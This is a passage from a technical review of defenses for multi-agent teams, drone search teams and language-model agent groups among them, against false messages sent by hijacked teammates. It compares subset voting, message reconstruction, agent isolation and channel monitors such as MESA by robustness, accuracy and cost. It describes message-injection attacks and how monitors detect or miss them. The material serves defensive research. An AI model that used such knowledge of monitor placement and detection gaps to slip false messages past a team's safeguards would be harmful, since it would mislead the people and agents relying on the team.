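Except in exact ties, the number of witnesses needed to change the vote is one more than the number of false messages tolerated, whatever the team size. A message appears in the same number of subsets whether it is true or false, so a rule that stops two false messages from changing the vote also stops two true ones.

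A lone witness's report can still win the vote if the other subsets disagree. If the remaining 28 pairs split evenly among four search directions, each direction gets 7 votes and the ravine wins with 8. That is too few to certify the result against two false messages, which requires 16.

### Two worlds with the same messages

A cleverer way of counting the messages wouldn't solve this. Consider two possible situations:

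- **World A.** The hiker is in the ravine. Drone 4 is honest and reports it, while the other drones report empty ground in their own sectors.
- **World B.** The hiker is somewhere nobody has looked. An attacker controls drone 4 and sends exactly the same report, and the other drones send the same messages as in world A.

If the receiver hasn't seen the ravine and its history is the same in both worlds, its input is identical, so any rule sends it to the ravine with the same probability $q$ in both. It makes the wrong choice with probability $1-q$ in world A and $q$ in world B. These probabilities add up to 1, so no rule can both follow the honest report and reject the lie.

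The designer has to trade the risk of ignoring a true report against the risk of following a false one. Suppose ignoring a true report loses the search 90 minutes, following a false one loses 10, and the agent follows reports with probability $q$. The expected losses are then $90(1-q)$ minutes if the report is true and $10q$ if it is false. The larger of the two is smallest at $q = 0.9$, where both equal 9 minutes. If the designer knows how often such reports are true, following them is better on average when that probability is above $10/(90+10)$, or 10%. A rule that always requires three witnesses doesn't take into account how much time each mistake would lose.

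Extra evidence helps more the more it differs between the two worlds. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the worlds in the probability of anything the receiver might observe. The two error probabilities must then add up to at least $1-\delta$. For example, a distant thermal camera might show a warm spot 50% of the time if the hiker is in the ravine and 5% of the time if not. Then $\delta$ is 0.45, and the error probabilities add up to at least 0.55.

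The evidence can come from several places:

- The receiver's own sensors can confirm or contradict a report, but only about places they cover.
- The receiver's memory helps if it has already searched the reported spot. The sender's record helps if the attacker has lied before.
- Authentication rules out the versions of world B in which the attacker altered the report in transit, but not those with a hijacked sender.
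- A later check can settle the matter. The receiver can fly close enough to look, or ask another drone to do so. This costs time, and it works only if a wrong first step is reversible.

### Subset size and clean return

The subset size $k$ controls how much performance the team loses to the defense. Sun and colleagues varied it in FoodCollector with no attack and with two false messages. A larger $k$ raised the reward without an attack but made the agent less robust, and their other tests gave similar results. When $k = N-1$, there is only one subset, so the method is equivalent to an ordinary undefended agent. By default, they use the largest $k$ that satisfies the condition for continuous actions.

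For overlapping numerical reports, even a small $k$ need not reduce accuracy much. Suppose each subset proposes the average of its reports and the honest errors follow a bell curve. With $k=1$, the ensemble takes the median of the reports, which needs about 57% more reports to be as accurate as a plain average. With $k=2$, it takes the median of all the pairwise averages, called the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which in a large team needs only about 5% more. InventoryManager is close to this case.

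Information that only one sender has doesn't benefit in this way. When only one sender has seen the hiker, averaging the other reports can't recover anything about the ravine.

### Conflicting results for subset voting without an attack

In Yu and colleagues' tests, subset voting was slow even without an attack, which they blamed on its reliance on consensus.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite. They added three defenses to T2MAC and I2C, two methods in which agents learn whom to message. In I2C, an agent estimates how much each teammate affects its own decisions. The table gives success rates in percent with no attack. "Reconstruction" is Xue and colleagues' R-MACRL, and DMAC is Ma and colleagues' own method, which retrains a team with its most important channels blocked.

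| Task and team size | Base method | No defense | Subset voting | Reconstruction | DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 9 | T2MAC | 81.2 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| Cooperative Navigation, 7 | T2MAC | 87.4 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 89.5 |
| Traffic Junction, 10 | T2MAC | 91.7 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| Predator Prey, 8 | T2MAC | 88.6 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| StarCraft, 9 | I2C | 76.9 | 77.1 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
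| Cooperative Navigation, 7 | I2C | 80.1 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 83.6 |
| Traffic Junction, 10 | I2C | 85.2 | 87.3 | 86.2 | 90.4 |
| Predator Prey, 8 | I2C | 82.4 | 84.2 | 82.9 | 88.1 |

(In Cooperative Navigation, agents have to reach different landmarks without colliding.)

Subset voting beat the undefended team in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.0 points. The table gives no margins of error, and a single one-point gap could easily be chance even with 1,000 games per figure, but eight gaps in the same direction are less likely to be. Training on random subsets may stop a team from depending too heavily on a few channels, which is also the idea behind DMAC. DMAC's larger gains may partly come from the extra training it gives the team.

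Reconstruction lowered the success rate in six of the eight comparisons. Ma and colleagues attribute the StarCraft loss to the filter altering messages that were already correct. The losses are mostly below one point, so the filter either made few such mistakes or made them on messages that had little effect on the outcome.

Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree about subset voting.

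**Team size.** With one attacker, the continuous condition simplifies to

$$k < \frac{N-1}{2}.$$

Yu and colleagues' teams of five are limited to a subset size of $k=1$, so each vote rests on one of the four incoming messages. Pairs would be no safer, even with the discrete actions in their tasks, because a certificate needs four of the six votes and only three pairs are clean when one message is corrupted. They don't say which subset size they used. Teams of seven to ten allow a $k$ of 2 to 4.

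In Yu and colleagues' Treasure Hunt, only one agent knows where each treasure is. If $k=1$, each vote is based on one sender's treasure, so the four votes may point in four directions, whereas an agent that reads all four messages can pick the nearest treasure. Song, Yao and colleagues' poor results for subset voting on Hallway fit this explanation. Cars at a junction can see some of their surroundings, so losing one message probably affects them less.

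Yu and colleagues counted the steps a team took to finish, while Ma and colleagues counted how often it succeeded. For example, if a task has a 40-step limit and a defense slows the team from 20 steps to 30, the team takes 50% longer but its success rate stays at 100%.

The results are therefore compatible. Subset voting probably reduces performance only slightly in a larger team whose messages overlap, but substantially in a small team whose members each know something different. A single study that varied team size and overlap separately would test this better than either of these studies.

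### Computation and delay

Defenses that run the same model repeatedly are easy to compare by the number of runs:

| Defense and setting | What it repeats | With the defense | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset voting, ten agents, pairs | Policy network, per agent and step | 36 | 1 |
| ROBOSAC, five teammates, one attacker | Object detection, per frame | About 3.7 on average | 1 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus, seven agents, six rounds | Language-model calls, per question | 91 | 7 |

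The last entry assumes that the undefended team votes on its first answers.

The delay depends on how long each run takes as well as on the number of runs. Sun and colleagues' policy network for FoodCollector has two hidden layers of 64 units. With nine agents and messages taken two at a time, one run takes roughly 12,000 multiplications, so all 28 runs take about 330,000. An ordinary processor can do that in well under a millisecond. ROBOSAC needs far fewer runs, but each fused detection took 27 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card.

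When ROBOSAC had to search for honest teammates in every frame, it ran at 14.2 frames per second, or about 70 milliseconds per frame. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 2.1 metres in that time, compared with 0.8 metres during a single fused detection. With a fixed team, the car could keep using the teammates it had already identified as honest, and the rate rose to 36.8 frames per second, almost the same as with no defense.

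Li and colleagues also tried skipping the car's own detection and comparing each result with the previous frame's. This raised the rate with changing teammates from 14.2 to 19.2 frames per second, but lowered average precision from 77.5 to 75.8 and the share of frames in which the search succeeded from 98% to 85%.

Language models are slower still. In Lee and colleagues' Self-Anchored Consensus, $n$ agents discuss a question for $T$ rounds. Each agent makes one call to answer and two more in every round, one to score its neighbors' answers and one to revise its own. The total is

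$$n(1 + 2T).$$

With seven agents and six rounds, each agent makes 13 calls, for a total of $7 \times 13 = 91$. The agents can work in parallel, but each must make its own calls in order, so at five seconds per call an answer takes 65 seconds instead of 5. The number of calls doesn't depend on how many neighbors an agent has, because one prompt covers them all, but more neighbors make the prompts longer. Denser networks, which withstand more unreliable agents, therefore require more computation.

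Some of those rounds may be unnecessary. In the 500-question mathematics test on a fully connected network, the strong agents' accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.5% by the second round and then barely changed, while the weak agents kept improving slowly. Stopping after two rounds would have taken 35 calls instead of 91.

Extra rounds can also lower accuracy. On the 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents in the fully connected network started at 83.3%, fell to 66.7% after one round, and scored 80.0%, 73.3%, 76.7%, 70.0% and 83.3% after the next five. Accuracy was also lower after odd-numbered rounds on the other two networks. The finding that discussion didn't reduce this team's accuracy therefore depends on stopping after round six, since the strong agents were 13 points below their starting accuracy after round five. An attacker was present throughout, so these figures don't show how the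 method would affect an entirely honest team.

### Isolating language-model agents

Many defenses for language-model teams cut off any agent they suspect. Shi and colleagues object that this also cuts off useful information, especially when the agent is central to the team. In a star of eight agents, isolating the central one removes all seven connections. Isolating an outer agent removes only one, but that agent may be the only one with access to certain information, such as a hiker's phone records.

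In Shi and colleagues' tests, accuracy was lower with defenses that isolate suspect agents than with the group's own SAIGuard, which blocks or replaces individual messages. Averaged over four kinds of attack, accuracy was 79.5% with G-Safeguard and 80.1% with XG-Guard, which both isolate suspects, compared with 89.8% with SAIGuard. Much of this gap may come from poorer detection rather than from isolation itself, because attacks succeeded about 17% of the time against each isolating defense, compared with 5% against SAIGuard.

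The comparison is fairer for the attack that alters messages between honest agents, because several defenses stopped nearly all of it. XG-Guard and another isolating defense, BlindGuard, both kept attack success below 1%. Accuracy was 87.0% with XG-Guard, 88.1% with BlindGuard and 89.0% with SAIGuard. Isolation itself may therefore have lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points on average.

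XG-Guard seems to have reduced accuracy more in one star-shaped team, from 85.1% without a defense to 82.5%, though it cut the success of this attack from 7.2% to 0.3%. BlindGuard reached 87.5% accuracy in the same layout, so the loss isn't inevitable. All these teams were under attack, and a test on honest teams would measure more directly how much isolation reduces performance.

A team can also lose less performance by monitoring fewer messages. Checking every channel adds delay and false alarms, so *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks the channels and monitors only the most important. The ranking combines the network's layout with how much accuracy on ordinary tasks drops when a channel is cut or its messages are blanked. The researchers also compared text embeddings to score whether a message's information was available elsewhere, but they dropped this score because it failed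 their validity check.

With a detector on one-fifth of the channels, MESA's placement prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for random placement. But clean performance was 93.3% with MESA's placement and 97.4% with random placement. If those clean performance figures are shares of the undefended team's performance, MESA lost slightly more performance per attack prevented. It prevented 4.8 percentage points of attacks for each point of clean performance lost, while random placement prevented 5.4. This is natural because MESA ranks channels by how much the team needs them, and a false alarm does the most harm on the channels the team needs most.
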